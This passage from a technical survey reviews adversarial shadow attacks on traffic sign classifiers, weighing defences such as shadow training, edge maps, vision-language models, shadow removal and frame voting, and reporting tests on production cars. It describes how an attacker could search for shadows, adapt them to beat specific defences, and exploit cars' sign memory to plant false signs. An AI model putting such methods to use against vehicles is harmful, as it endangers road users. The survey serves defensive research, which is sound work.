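where $J$ is the classifier's error on the correct label $y$, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the shadow search. The maximum inside the brackets stands for a complete search for the worst shadow on one picture. Against the undefended networks, a successful search took about 100 queries on average, so each pass would need roughly a hundred times the usual number of predictions. The cost would rise as the network became harder to fool.

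Zhong and colleagues considered this too slow. They gave each picture one random shadow per pass, with random corners and a random $k$, which replaces the maximum with an average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{V},\,k}\Big[J\big(f_\theta(\mathcal{S}(x, \mathcal{P}_{\mathcal{V}}, \mathcal{M}, k)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The table gives the results at $k = 0.43$. Robustness is the share of pictures on which the attack fails.

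| Network | Accuracy on clean pictures | Robustness | Queries per successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 99.63% | 1.73% | 91 |
| LISA-CNN, retrained | 99.56% | 40.93% | 850 |
| GTSRB-CNN | 99.00% | 9.53% | 127 |
| GTSRB-CNN, retrained | 98.91% | 25.57% | 465 |

Zhong and colleagues ran the search again on the retrained networks, so they tested the defence against shadows chosen to defeat it. Retraining lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the attack still succeeded on 59% of the LISA pictures and 74% of the GTSRB pictures.

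Training on random shadows helps at first, because many triangles fool an untrained network. As training continues, harmful triangles become rare. Suppose 1% of triangles still cause an error on a particular picture. Training uses one of them about once in 100 passes, and the average error on that picture is already so low that there is little left to correct. But an attacker who tries 500 random triangles has a 99.3% chance ($1 - 0.99^{500}$) of finding a harmful one, and a particle swarm search should need fewer attempts.

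A compromise that takes less computation would be to draw ten random shadows for each picture and train on the worst one. In the same example, this would raise the chance of including a harmful shadow from 1% to almost 10% per pass. Zhong and colleagues do not report testing this.

The retrained network can also fail on shadows designed for a different network. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* tested its five altered Street View pictures on a LISA-CNN trained on shadows. The network read the stop and yield signs correctly but gave the other three the same wrong labels as the ordinary LISA-CNN did.

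### Edge and threshold maps

People can read a shaded sign partly because the outlines of its digits and symbols remain visible. In *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, Wang and colleagues gave the classifier a map of these outlines as a fourth channel, alongside red, green and blue, and tried two kinds of map.

The first is a threshold map, which contains only black and white. A pixel $s_{ij}$ becomes white if it is brighter than a weighted average of the 3 by 3 block around it:

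$$b_{ij} = \begin{cases} 255 & \text{if } s_{ij} > \sum_{(x,y)} G_{xy}\, s_{xy} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The weights $G_{xy}$ add up to one and are largest at the centre of the block. If a shadow multiplies every pixel in the block by the same factor, the factor cancels out when a pixel is compared with its local average. A pixel of 200 with a local average of 180 becomes white. A shadow that multiplies both values by 0.43 lowers them to 86 and 77, and the pixel is still white. A fixed threshold of 128 for the whole picture would turn the shadowed pixel black.

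The factor does not cancel at the shadow's edge, where a block contains both lit and shaded pixels. The lit pixels are brighter than their local average, so a thin white line appears along the shadow's outline. In a picture 32 pixels wide, that line could be nearly as thick as the stroke of a digit.

The second kind is an edge map, made with a method that John Canny published in 1986:

1. Blur the picture slightly to reduce noise.
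2. Calculate how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, and in which direction.
3. Keep a pixel only if the change there is larger than at its two neighbours in that direction.
4. Accept pixels above a high threshold as edges and reject those below a low one. Keep the pixels in between only if they connect to an accepted edge.

Wang and colleagues set the two thresholds from the picture's median brightness $\mu$:

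$$t_{\text{low}} = \max(0,\; 0.67\mu) \qquad\qquad t_{\text{high}} = \min(255,\; 1.33\mu)$$

With a median of 120, the thresholds are about 80 and 160. An edge of strength 180 passes in full light, but a shadow that multiplies brightness by 0.43 reduces it to 77, below the lower threshold, and the edge disappears from the map. Wang and colleagues therefore expected edge maps to do worse than threshold maps in dark shadows.

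They trained the network on four versions of the data, with and without random shadows, each with and without small rotations, shifts and shears. The defence therefore includes the random-shadow training of Zhong and colleagues. The table gives its robustness on GTSRB at six of the twelve values of $k$ tested, averaged over five trials. The "random shadows" column gives the robustness from random-shadow training without a map.

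| $k$ | No defence | Random shadows | Threshold map | Edge map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.63% | 15.89% | 73.82% | 75.41% |
| 0.30 | 4.86% | 20.39% | 75.12% | 76.82% |
| 0.43 | 9.53% | 28.38% | 76.63% | 78.02% |
| 0.50 | 12.85% | 30.26% | 76.71% | 79.33% |
| 0.60 | 19.64% | 43.01% | 79.65% | 81.97% |
| 0.70 | 33.27% | 55.30% | 78.57% | 85.46% |

This is a large improvement, and accuracy on clean pictures stayed at about 98%. Contrary to expectation, edge maps did better than threshold maps at every value of $k$, although their robustness depended more on the shadow's darkness. Some of the gain over random-shadow training may come from the rotated and sheared pictures rather than from the maps.

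The network still receives the three colour channels, which a shadow changes as much as before. It may continue to rely on them, which could explain why shadows still fool it even though they leave most of the threshold map unchanged. Successful attacks on the edge-map network at $k = 0.43$ took an average of 456 queries, about the same as Zhong and colleagues needed for their retrained network.

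The search ran against the defended network, so it could find any weakness that triangles exposed. But Wang and colleagues reused the original attack code rather than designing an attack against the maps. An attacker who knew about the defence could use shadows with more corners, which worked much better on the undefended GTSRB-CNN. The attacker could also position a shadow so that its outline joined or crossed a digit in the map.

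Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the defence relies partly on gradient masking, which hides the gradients that many attacks follow. A tiny change to the picture usually does not change a pixel in the black-and-white map, so the gradient through the map is zero. Gradient masking does not explain the results in the table, because a particle swarm needs no gradients. But it makes success against gradient-based attacks less convincing, since an attacker can replace the sharp step between black and white with a smooth curve when calculating the gradient.

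A shorter 2023 workshop version by Wang and colleagues reports two tests with pixel noise. The caption calls the figures attack success rates, but the text makes sense only if they measure robustness. Against the fast gradient sign method, robustness was 37.4% without a defence, 85.3% with adversarial training alone, and 90.2% to 91.5% with a map added. Against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, the corresponding figures were 2.4%, 16.9%, and 20.4% to 23.2%. Most of the gain in both tests came from adversarial training. The paper wrongly describes Carlini-Wagner as gradient-free.

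The 2022 version also concludes that the defence resists other optical attacks, although it says elsewhere that testing the defence against them was impractical. The 2023 version drops this conclusion. Both versions call the defence a starting point and describe its robustness as "insufficient for critical tasks like sign recognition". With the better map, the attack still worked on more than one in five pictures at $k = 0.43$.

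### Standard defences and text descriptions

General defences against adversarial examples do little against shadows and often make the classifier worse. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, tested six on two sign classifiers, using shadowed GTSRB pictures. JPEG compression lowered accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, and randomly resizing the picture lowered it by 15 to 25. The best result was a gain of 2.3 points on one classifier, from reducing the number of colour levels. JPEG compression and reduced colour depth also did little against strips of sunlight on a road.

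The team also tried adversarial training without using shadows as training examples. It raised accuracy on the shadowed pictures from 56% to 69% for one network and from 23% to 60% for the other. But accuracy on clean pictures fell from about 95% to 74% and from 96% to 68%, a much larger drop than with random-shadow training. A car passes many more untouched signs than attacked ones, so this training would probably do more harm than good.

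Vision-language models did much better. After the team trained them on road signs, NVILA-8B read about 98% of the attacked pictures correctly and Qwen-VL about 83%. However, these models are far larger than an ordinary sign classifier. The figures are also evidence of resistance only if the shadows were designed to fool these models, because a shadow designed for another network may not work on them.

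MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to pass some of this resistance on to smaller networks. NVILA first writes a description of each type of sign, such as a white sign with a red border and the number 50. A second model converts the descriptions and the names of the signs into lists of numbers, which stay fixed. The small network then trains on clean pictures to minimise

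$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{proto}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification error. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is low when the network's internal representation of a picture is close to the description of the correct sign, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{proto}}$ is low when the network's scores reflect how similar the signs' names are. The car runs only the small network, so the method adds no computation on the road.

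The table gives accuracy on shadowed pictures with ordinary training and with text, using $\lambda = \mu = 1$.

| Network | GTSRB, ordinary | GTSRB, with text | LISA, ordinary | LISA, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 61.4% | 73.9% | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 56.7% | 65.9% | 58.4% | 64.8% |
| Swin-T | 71.1% | 74.4% | 60.5% | 65.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.1% | 76.3% | 60.2% | 70.3% |

Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons. The two text terms worked better together than separately. On ResNet-18 with GTSRB pictures, they added 3.0 and 4.9 points individually and 12.5 points together. The content of the text also matters. Training with irrelevant text left the same network 6.4 points less accurate on shadowed pictures than ordinary training did.

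These figures are not comparable with the robustness of the edge maps, because MohajerAnsari and colleagues searched for shadows on GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN and then tested all the other networks on the same pictures. Even with ordinary training, those networks classified most of the pictures correctly. A search aimed directly at the defended networks would probably succeed more often, but the team leaves such attacks to future work.

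Some of the published numbers also need checking. With text, all four networks classified 99.99% of the clean GTSRB pictures correctly, compared with 99.71% for the best network on the benchmark's own list. Four different designs would be unlikely to reach the same near-perfect score unless the test pictures closely resembled the training pictures.

For standard defences, the 2025 paper reports 12 changes in accuracy on shadowed pictures. Eight of these reappear in the 2026 paper, identical to the second decimal place, but for different networks. For instance, the 2025 figures for ViT-small match the 2026 figures for Swin-T, although the two networks started from accuracies of 23% and 71%. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the two papers do not provide independent evidence about those defences.

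### Spatial transformers

A network's design can also help, as the strong results of spatial transformers in the tests of Khan and colleagues suggest. A spatial transformer is a small network that examines the picture first and predicts six numbers. These determine where each pixel of a new, realigned picture comes from:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{\text{old}} \\ y_{\text{old}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \theta_{11} & \theta_{12} & \theta_{13} \\ \theta_{21} & \theta_{22} & \theta_{23} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_{\text{new}} \\ y_{\text{new}} \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

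With suitable numbers, this enlarges, straightens and centres the sign, so the classifier has less variation in position and angle to handle.

It is less obvious why realigning a picture would help against shadows, since the shadow moves with the sign and stays just as dark. The transformer may have learned to enlarge the symbol and crop out the rest of the sign, including some of the shadow. Or the networks with transformers may have been better in other ways. Adding a transformer to an existing classifier and changing nothing else would help separate these explanations.

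An attacker could also target a spatial transformer, because it processes the shaded picture. A shadow that led it to enlarge the wrong part of the sign could remove information the classifier needs. Khan and colleagues suggest also training on pictures with similar disturbances, so that a developer need not rely on the network's design alone.

### Removing the shadow

If software could erase the shadow first, the classifier would not have to deal with it. Guo and colleagues describe a shadow remover as a network $\mathcal{G}$ that takes a shaded picture and often also a mask $M$ of the shaded area:

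$$\hat{I}_{\text{lit}} = \mathcal{G}(I_{\text{shadow}},\, M;\, \theta)$$

Some shadow-removal methods estimate how much the shadow darkened an area and brighten it to match. Others learn from pairs of photographs of the same scene with and without the shadow.

Even imperfect removal should weaken the attack. If a shadow has $k = 0.43$ and the remover estimates it as 0.50, brightening the area based on that estimate leaves its lightness at 0.43 / 0.50, or 86% of its unshadowed value. The remaining shadow is paler than any that Zhong and colleagues tested, and their attacks succeeded less often as shadows became paler.

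The edges are harder to repair. According to Guo and colleagues, hard shadows often leave visible traces because a remover cannot easily distinguish a sharp shadow edge from a real edge in the scene. On a sign, such a trace could look like part of a digit. The remover could also mistake a sign's black symbol for a shadow and brighten it, which would make clean signs harder to read.

The performance of shadow removers also depends heavily on the shadows in their training data. Guo and colleagues trained several removers on a dataset of mostly hard shadows, then tested them on photographs with soft ones. Before removal, the photographs had an average error of 15.98 compared with their shadow-free versions. The best remover reduced this to 6.01, but another, BMNet, raised it to 50.79. On pictures like its training data, BMNet had reduced the error from 8.40 to 2.97.

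Shadow removal can be fast enough for live video. The fastest method took 6 milliseconds to process a 256-by-256-pixel image on a workstation graphics card, and a camera running at 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame. The slowest method took 31 seconds. But most methods process each video frame separately, which can make the result flicker and might cause the sign's label to change from frame to frame.

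Attackers can also target the shadow-removal network itself. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Image Shadow Removal with Shadow-adaptive Attacks* (2024) adds pixel noise designed to make removers fail. Noise is easier to see in dark areas, so the attack allows less of it there than in bright areas. A roadside attacker could instead run the usual shadow search on the remover and classifier together to look for shadows that the remover handles badly.

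Inpainting goes further than shadow removal by replacing suspicious parts of the picture. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* uses it to repair signs before classification and reports an average accuracy gain of 54.8% for three recognition models. That average is for light patches in general, so it does not show how well the method works on shadows. The method may also be less suitable for shadows, because the digits under a shadow are darker but still present, and inpainting replaces them with a guess.

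### Old photographs of the same sign

*Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* describes a defence based on Google Street View. The car looks up earlier pictures of the sign by its location, classifies them along with the current picture, and takes a majority vote. The defence relies on the fact that an attacker who shades a sign today cannot change photographs that somebody else took years ago.

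The paper tested this on its five shadowed signs, using three older pictures of each, some dating back as far as 2016. LISA-CNN classified all 15 older pictures correctly, with confidence scores from 68% to 95%, so the vote was three to one for the correct label every time. The paper bases its claim of 100% effectiveness on these votes.

When the three archived pictures produce matching votes, the current picture cannot affect the result. The defence is then equivalent to looking up the sign, which a stored map of sign types could do with less computation. It also fails when the sign has changed. If a road's limit has dropped from 50 to 30, three old pictures of the 50 sign will outvote a correct reading of the new one.

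The paper suggests issuing a warning when old and new readings disagree, but notes that the sign may simply have changed. New signs and temporary signs at roadworks would have no earlier readings for comparison. The defence also assumes that the attacker cannot falsify the car's location and that the car has either an internet connection or stored pictures. Automatically downloaded images were often too low in resolution, so some signs required manual screenshots from the Street View website.

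### Voting over frames

The car's own camera also provides many pictures of each sign. If each frame gives the correct label with probability $p$, and errors in different frames are independent, a majority of $n$ frames is correct with probability

$$P = \sum_{m > n/2} \binom{n}{m}\, p^m (1-p)^{n-m}$$

If each frame is classified correctly with probability $p = 0.7$ and errors are independent, a majority vote over seven frames is right 87% of the time. With $p = 0.3$, the vote is right only 13% of the time, so voting increases the error rate when most frames are misclassified. Errors caused by a shadow are also far from independent, because the same triangle covers the same part of the sign in every frame.

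Voting across frames would not have produced the correct label in Zhong and colleagues' outdoor video, however many frames were counted. If the wrong labels had varied between frames, the software could have detected the disagreement and ignored the sign. But the researchers' second search looks for a stable wrong label, which largely removes that warning.

A newer defence combines voting with a second camera. Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2026), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, use one camera with a wide view and one with a narrow view for longer distances. The defence has four steps:

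1. Reduce the number of colour levels and apply a median filter to remove fine noise.
2. Divide the detector's raw scores by 3 before converting them to confidence scores, which makes the detector less certain.
3. For each frame, use the camera whose scores have the lower entropy, a measure of uncertainty.
4. Take a weighted vote over five to seven frames, giving more weight to sharp frames with high contrast and confident detections.

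For confidence scores $p_c$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$. The team tested the defence on 100 one-second video sequences of signs and traffic lights, with disturbances such as glare, rain and dirt. The share of objects that the system missed or misread fell from 37.4% to 18.2%. Under an attack with pixel noise designed to defeat the defence, it fell from 42.1% to 26.4%, which the team considers too high for a highly automated car.

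These tests did not include shadows chosen by a search, and several steps seem poorly suited to such shadows. Dividing all the scores by 3 does not change which label comes first. Choosing the more certain camera could help the attacker, because Zhong and colleagues' second search looks for shadows that produce confident wrong answers. Suppose one camera gives 0.60 to "speed limit 25" and 0.40 to "speed limit 35", while the other gives 0.10 and 0.90. The second camera has the lower entropy, so the system wrongly reads the sign as 35.

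Both cameras also photograph the same shadow, which can remain on the sign throughout the car's approach. A longer vote would then contain no more correct readings than a short one. Even a seven-frame vote delays the result by up to 233 milliseconds, during which a car at 95 km/h travels about 6 metres. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, extending the vote to 30 frames improved detection by only 0.5 percentage points and increased the delay to one second.

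## What the attacks show about classifiers and about cars in use

Much of the theory of adversarial examples assumes that an attacker changes each pixel only slightly. A shadow can change pixels much more, turning white paint grey across half a sign, yet a person can still read the number.

### The size of the change

Wang, Mayor and colleagues tried to fit shadows into the existing theory by calculating the most a shadow can change any pixel. Their bound, in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, is

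$$\|x_{\text{adv}} - x\|_\infty \;\le\; \|M\|_\infty \cdot 100\,|k - 1|$$

The left side is the largest change to any red, green or blue value. $M$ is a matrix that is supposed to convert LAB to RGB, and its norm limits how much the conversion can enlarge a change. The rest comes from the shadow simulation, which multiplies L by $k$ and so changes it by $|k-1|$ times its value. Since L is at most 100, a pixel can lose up to 57 points of lightness at $k = 0.43$.

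The proof has a gap because the conversion from LAB to RGB is not linear, so no single matrix can perform it. A bound of the same form would hold if the conversion's steepest slope replaced $\|M\|$. For a particular colour, calculating the change directly is simpler. At $k = 0.43$, a white pixel's RGB values, on a scale from 0 to 1, fall by about 0.60, from 1 to about 0.40.

In their test with the fast gradient sign method, the team let each pixel value change by only 0.007, less than two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The shadow changes white paint by about 86 times as much. Wang, Mayor and colleagues write that noise as large as their bound allows "completely destroys the image", so they left out a test with noise of that size.

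Noise and shadow have such different effects because noise can lighten one pixel while darkening its neighbour. With a budget of 0.60, noise could make a white background darker than the black digits on it. A shadow darkens both, so the background stays lighter than the digits and their outlines remain visible.

### Why guarantees for small changes do not cover shadows

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Yan and Yin describe a common one, randomised smoothing. The software adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies them all and returns the most frequent label. If that label has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other label has at most $p_B$, the answer cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than

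$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the guaranteed radius is $R = 1.16$. A shadow over a quarter of a 32 by 32 picture affects 768 colour values. If it lowers each by 0.46, as it would on the pale grey patch used in earlier examples, the size of the change is 12.7, about eleven times the guaranteed radius. To extend the guarantee to this change at the same probabilities, $\sigma$ would have to be about 5.5. That is more than five times the difference between black and white, which is too much noise for any classifier to recognise a sign.

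Extending the guarantee beyond $R$ would require more information about the classifier, not just a better proof. Yan and Yin cite a theorem that, for any alteration larger than $R$, there is some classifier with the same probabilities whose smoothed answer changes.

A classifier that tells signs apart cannot guarantee the same answer under every change of up to 0.5 per pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changes of that size can turn any picture into a uniform mid-grey, so the classifier would have to label the grey picture both "stop" and "speed limit 25". A shadow with $k = 0.43$ changes white paint by more than 0.5, so no such guarantee can cover it.

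A guarantee that covered only shadows would be more realistic, because a triangular shadow of fixed darkness is defined by just six numbers. For one 32 by 32 photograph, a developer could test all 178 million triangles with corners on whole pixels in about half an hour, at 100,000 pictures per second. The result would be exact, but only for simulated shadows of one darkness on one photograph.

The 2022 version of *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* lists a "certifiable defense" among its contributions, but the main text contains only the bound. The 2023 version drops the claim.

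### What the classifier relies on

A classifier that relied on a sign's outline and digits, as people do, should still read the sign if they remain visible in shadow. Wang, Mayor and colleagues investigated why shadows fool the classifier using saliency maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most affect its output. They concluded that GTSRB-CNN relies on areas inside the sign, but not necessarily on its text or outline. They suggest that the network learned little from outlines because most signs share one of a few shapes.

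This evidence is weak because the paper shows saliency maps for only one sign, with and without a shadow, and does not measure how much of the marked area falls on the digits, the border or the plain background. Saliency maps also describe the effect of small changes, while a shadow makes a large one. Relying on the inside of a speed limit sign is also not a flaw in a classifier, since the outline is the same whether the limit is 30 or 50.

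Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared people and machines more directly in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to make sets of pictures that sign detectors would mistake for stop signs, with each set missing one feature of a real stop sign. They then asked 100 people whether they saw a stop sign.

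| Feature left out | People who saw a stop sign | Pictures detected as a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 35% | 62% |
| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Pattern | 37% | 71% |
| Text | 19% | 82% |
| All four | 16% | 54% |

Apart from signs with no features at all, people recognised signs without the word least often. The detectors did best on the signs without the word, so they seem to need it less than people do. However, the team made only three pictures for each row and optimised them to fool a detector, so the pictures show what a detector will accept as a stop sign, which may differ from what it uses to recognise a real one. A stop sign is also a special case because its colour and shape are enough to identify it, whereas a classifier cannot use them to tell a 25 sign from a 35 sign.

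Neither study establishes why a triangular shadow changes a classifier's output. A direct test would be to shade the digits, the border or the blank background alone, with the same area and darkness each time, and compare the errors.

### Searched-for shadows and ordinary ones

A success rate of 98% for the shadow attack means that a search found at least one harmful shadow for 98% of the pictures. It does not mean that 98% of shadows are harmful. In symbols, with $f$ as the label the classifier outputs, the two quantities are

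$$\Pr_{x}\big[\text{some } \mathcal{V} \text{ gives } f(\mathcal{S}(x, \mathcal{V})) \neq y\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr_{x,\;\mathcal{V} \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f(\mathcal{S}(x, \mathcal{V})) \neq y\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the range of shadows that trees, poles and buildings cast on signs. The left-hand figure matters if somebody is trying to fool the car. The right-hand one matters on every sunny day, and the shadow attack experiments do not measure it.

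How often a random triangle would cause an error can't be determined from the average query counts. At $k = 0.43$, successful attacks on LISA-CNN took 91 queries on average. Suppose, for simplicity, that the search had guessed at random. If every picture had the same share of harmful triangles, that share would be one in 91, or about 1%. But if one in two triangles caused an error on half the pictures, and one in 180 did on the other half, the average would also be 91 queries, and a random triangle would cause an error about 25% of the time.

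Accuracy on ordinary photographs sets a rough upper limit on how often a classifier misreads signs in natural shade. The best network on the GTSRB list misread 0.29% of the test pictures, which presumably include some partly shaded signs. If such signs made up 5% of the test set, the network misread at most 5.8% of them, even if all its errors were on shaded signs. The same calculation gives a limit of 20% for the GTSRB-CNN that Zhong and colleagues attacked. So the best classifiers probably cope with most ordinary shade, but the older GTSRB-CNN could still make frequent errors.

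Other attacks also show how much the two quantities can differ. On a speed limit sign, retroreflective patches chosen by a search fooled models far more often than randomly placed ones did. The *LanEvil* benchmark measured the effect of ordinary shadows on lane detectors, and they lowered accuracy by about 7%.

Even a low error rate could matter on a busy road. As the sun moves, the shadow of a fixed pole can pass over many parts of a sign in one day, and any position that causes an error affects every car that arrives while the shadow is there.

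### Larger and newer classifiers

Shadow attacks also work on classifiers more modern than LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, which are small networks with designs from 2017 or earlier. When *Adversarial Wear and Tear* ran the search directly against eight newer classifiers, including three transformers, they misread between 53% and 94% of the shaded signs. This is evidence that the two older networks are not unusually easy to fool.

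The shadows in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* were an easier challenge because MohajerAnsari and colleagues designed them for the two small networks. They used the same method for natural light and printed stickers. The table gives the range of error rates for four newer networks with ordinary training: ResNet-18, ResNet-34, Swin-T and ViT-B/16.

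| Pictures | GTSRB errors | LISA errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.5% to 4.0% | 0.7% to 1.4% |
| Shadows | 28.9% to 43.3% | 38.4% to 41.6% |
| Natural light | 24.2% to 28.9% | 51.6% to 59.2% |
| Stickers | 33.1% to 49.6% | 43.2% to 56.4% |

An attacker who had never queried these networks could therefore make them misread at least 24% of the signs with any of the three methods. Shadows transferred about as well as the alternatives on GTSRB and less well on LISA. All the shadows were digital. The team photographed one real sign, with printed bars on it instead of a shadow, from four distances, and the four networks read it correctly in 6 of 16 cases.

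### Vision-language models

Vision-language models are trained on far more varied pictures than sign classifiers are, which might make them harder to fool. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested six of them on GTSRB. Without further training, the models identified only 1% to 31% of ordinary signs, perhaps partly because they had not learned the dataset's names for the signs. The team then trained one copy of each model on signs alone and another on signs, steering and vehicle detection together. The table compares their accuracy with that of two conventional classifiers.

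| Model | Clean signs | Shadowed signs | Shadowed signs, trained on three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 95.9% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| LLaVA-13B | 97.2% | 86.5% | 89.0% |
| MoE-LLaVA | 95.2% | 80.0% | 81.5% |
| MobileVLM | 88.2% | 79.6% | 79.1% |
| Qwen-VL | 95.8% | 82.8% | 81.7% |
| NVILA-8B | 99.0% | 86.0% | 91.1% |
| YOLOv5-cls | 94.9% | 55.8% | |
| ViT-small | 96.2% | 23.1% | |

The figure of about 98% for NVILA-8B on attacked signs, quoted earlier among the defences, comes from the paper's introduction, but the detailed results give 86.0% and 91.1%. The abstract reports that accuracy fell by less than 8% on average, but that average covers all three driving tasks. For signs alone, the average drop was 12.7 percentage points.

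Those are much smaller drops than the two conventional classifiers had. However, the team does not say in the paper which network it designed the shadows for. If it was one of the conventional classifiers, the comparison favours the vision-language models. ViT-small did unusually badly, while ViT-B/16, a larger version of the same design, correctly classified 68.1% of the shadowed GTSRB signs in the team's 2026 paper. Size may explain part of the gap, but so could the use of different shadows.

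The paper also misreports an earlier result. It gives the accuracy of GTSRB-CNN under the shadow attack as 1.77%, which is Zhong and colleagues' figure for LISA-CNN. The correct figure is 9.53%.

The shadow attack caused four versions of CLIP to make errors on only 5% to 21% of pictures, but these were photographs of everyday scenes rather than cropped signs. The newest model in either experiment dates from late 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the much stronger vision-language models available in 2026.

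Speed is another obstacle to using these models in cars. MohajerAnsari and colleagues measured 851 milliseconds per picture for LLaVA-7B on a data-centre graphics card, and 80 milliseconds for NVILA. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 12 metres while LLaVA-7B processes one picture, and about 1 metre while NVILA does. Compressing LLaVA-7B to save memory slowed it to 2.2 seconds per picture with 8-bit numbers and 11.7 seconds with 4-bit numbers.

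### What a classifier lacks

Besides a detector and a classifier, a car's sign-recognition system may include a tracker that links detections across frames, a memory of signs already seen, and a map to check them against. Each part can correct an error or introduce a new one, so an attack's success rate against a classifier does not measure how often cars would obey the wrong sign.

The protection that the extra parts provide varies from car to car. Wang, Xie and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the US for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. At least 13 brands offered sign recognition with a front camera, and for 12 of those the researchers found no mention of any other source of information, such as a map. Manufacturers may not document everything, but a driver can't assume that a map would correct a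 misread sign.

### Thirty attacks on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues also tested whether published attacks work on cars on sale to the public. They borrowed or rented four 2023 and 2024 models from major brands, and agreed with the manufacturers not to say which car gave which result. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both.

The team chose three attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from a detector. All three had already worked on physical signs against models other than the ones used to design them. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. Against the original target models, the rebuilt versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, close to or better than the published rates.

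The team designed each attack on two research detectors, which gave six stickered versions of each sign. Across five combinations of car and sign type, this made 30 attacks to test. They drove past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a car park in afternoon sun.

The cars recognised the clean signs in all 15 runs. Two of the 30 attacks worked every time, and the other 28 never worked. Both successes were on the stop sign, with the car that could recognise both types of sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models. The attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* failed, although it had fooled a commercial car in that paper's tests.

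Three runs are too few to rule out any single attack. An attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three runs about one time in 16. But 84 failures in 84 runs make it very unlikely that most of these attacks work often on these cars.

The team's estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023 is too high. It includes every car sold by five brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four.

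### Memory of signs already seen

The researchers traced part of the difference to the cars' memory. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for up to a minute. When they drove past the sign's location, three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars kept the detection until they had passed that spot, whereas ordinary tracking keeps one for about three seconds at most.

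Memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because a single correct detection is enough to store it. It makes a false sign easier to plant, because one false detection is also enough. Suppose the car has $n$ separate chances to store a sign, and the attack succeeds on each with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chances of success over the whole approach are then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n \qquad\qquad P_{\text{plant}} = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

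With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 5$, hiding a sign works 3% of the time and planting one works 97% of the time.

Wang, Xie and colleagues used a more detailed version of this model to recalculate the results of the three hiding attacks on stop signs. They measured each attack at distances up to 30 metres, then estimated how often it would keep the sign hidden throughout an approach at 25 to 35 miles per hour. "Known model" means the team designed the attack using the same detector it was tested against. The other columns are averages over six detectors.

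| Attack | Known model, average over distances | Known model, whole approach | Other models, average over distances | Other models, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers by Eykholt's group (2018) | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019) | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A shadow attack instead aims to replace one label with another. The team did not test such attacks, but they explain how memory could affect them. If a car keeps the first label it stores for a speed limit sign, the attack has to work while the sign is still far away. If later readings replace earlier ones, the attack has to work just before the car passes the sign. Which rule production cars follow is unknown.

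As with voting over frames, the independence assumption fits shadows poorly. If a shadow fooled the classifier either throughout an approach or not at all, its success rate over the approach would equal its success rate on one frame, and memory would provide no protection. Real shadows probably fall between this case and full independence. In the tests on sequences of German signs, most of the triangles that caused errors in at least 17 of 30 pictures also caused errors in at least 29.

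### Tests on production cars

Researchers have fooled production cars with other methods. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) used their own classifiers to design altered speed limit signs, then printed the signs and drove past them in a car with commercial sign recognition. The signs fooled the car's system, although the researchers had no access to its confidence scores or network. The alterations used only shades of grey, to look like wear or sun damage. A shadow also mostly changes lightness, but it cannot reproduce the fine detail of a printed pattern.

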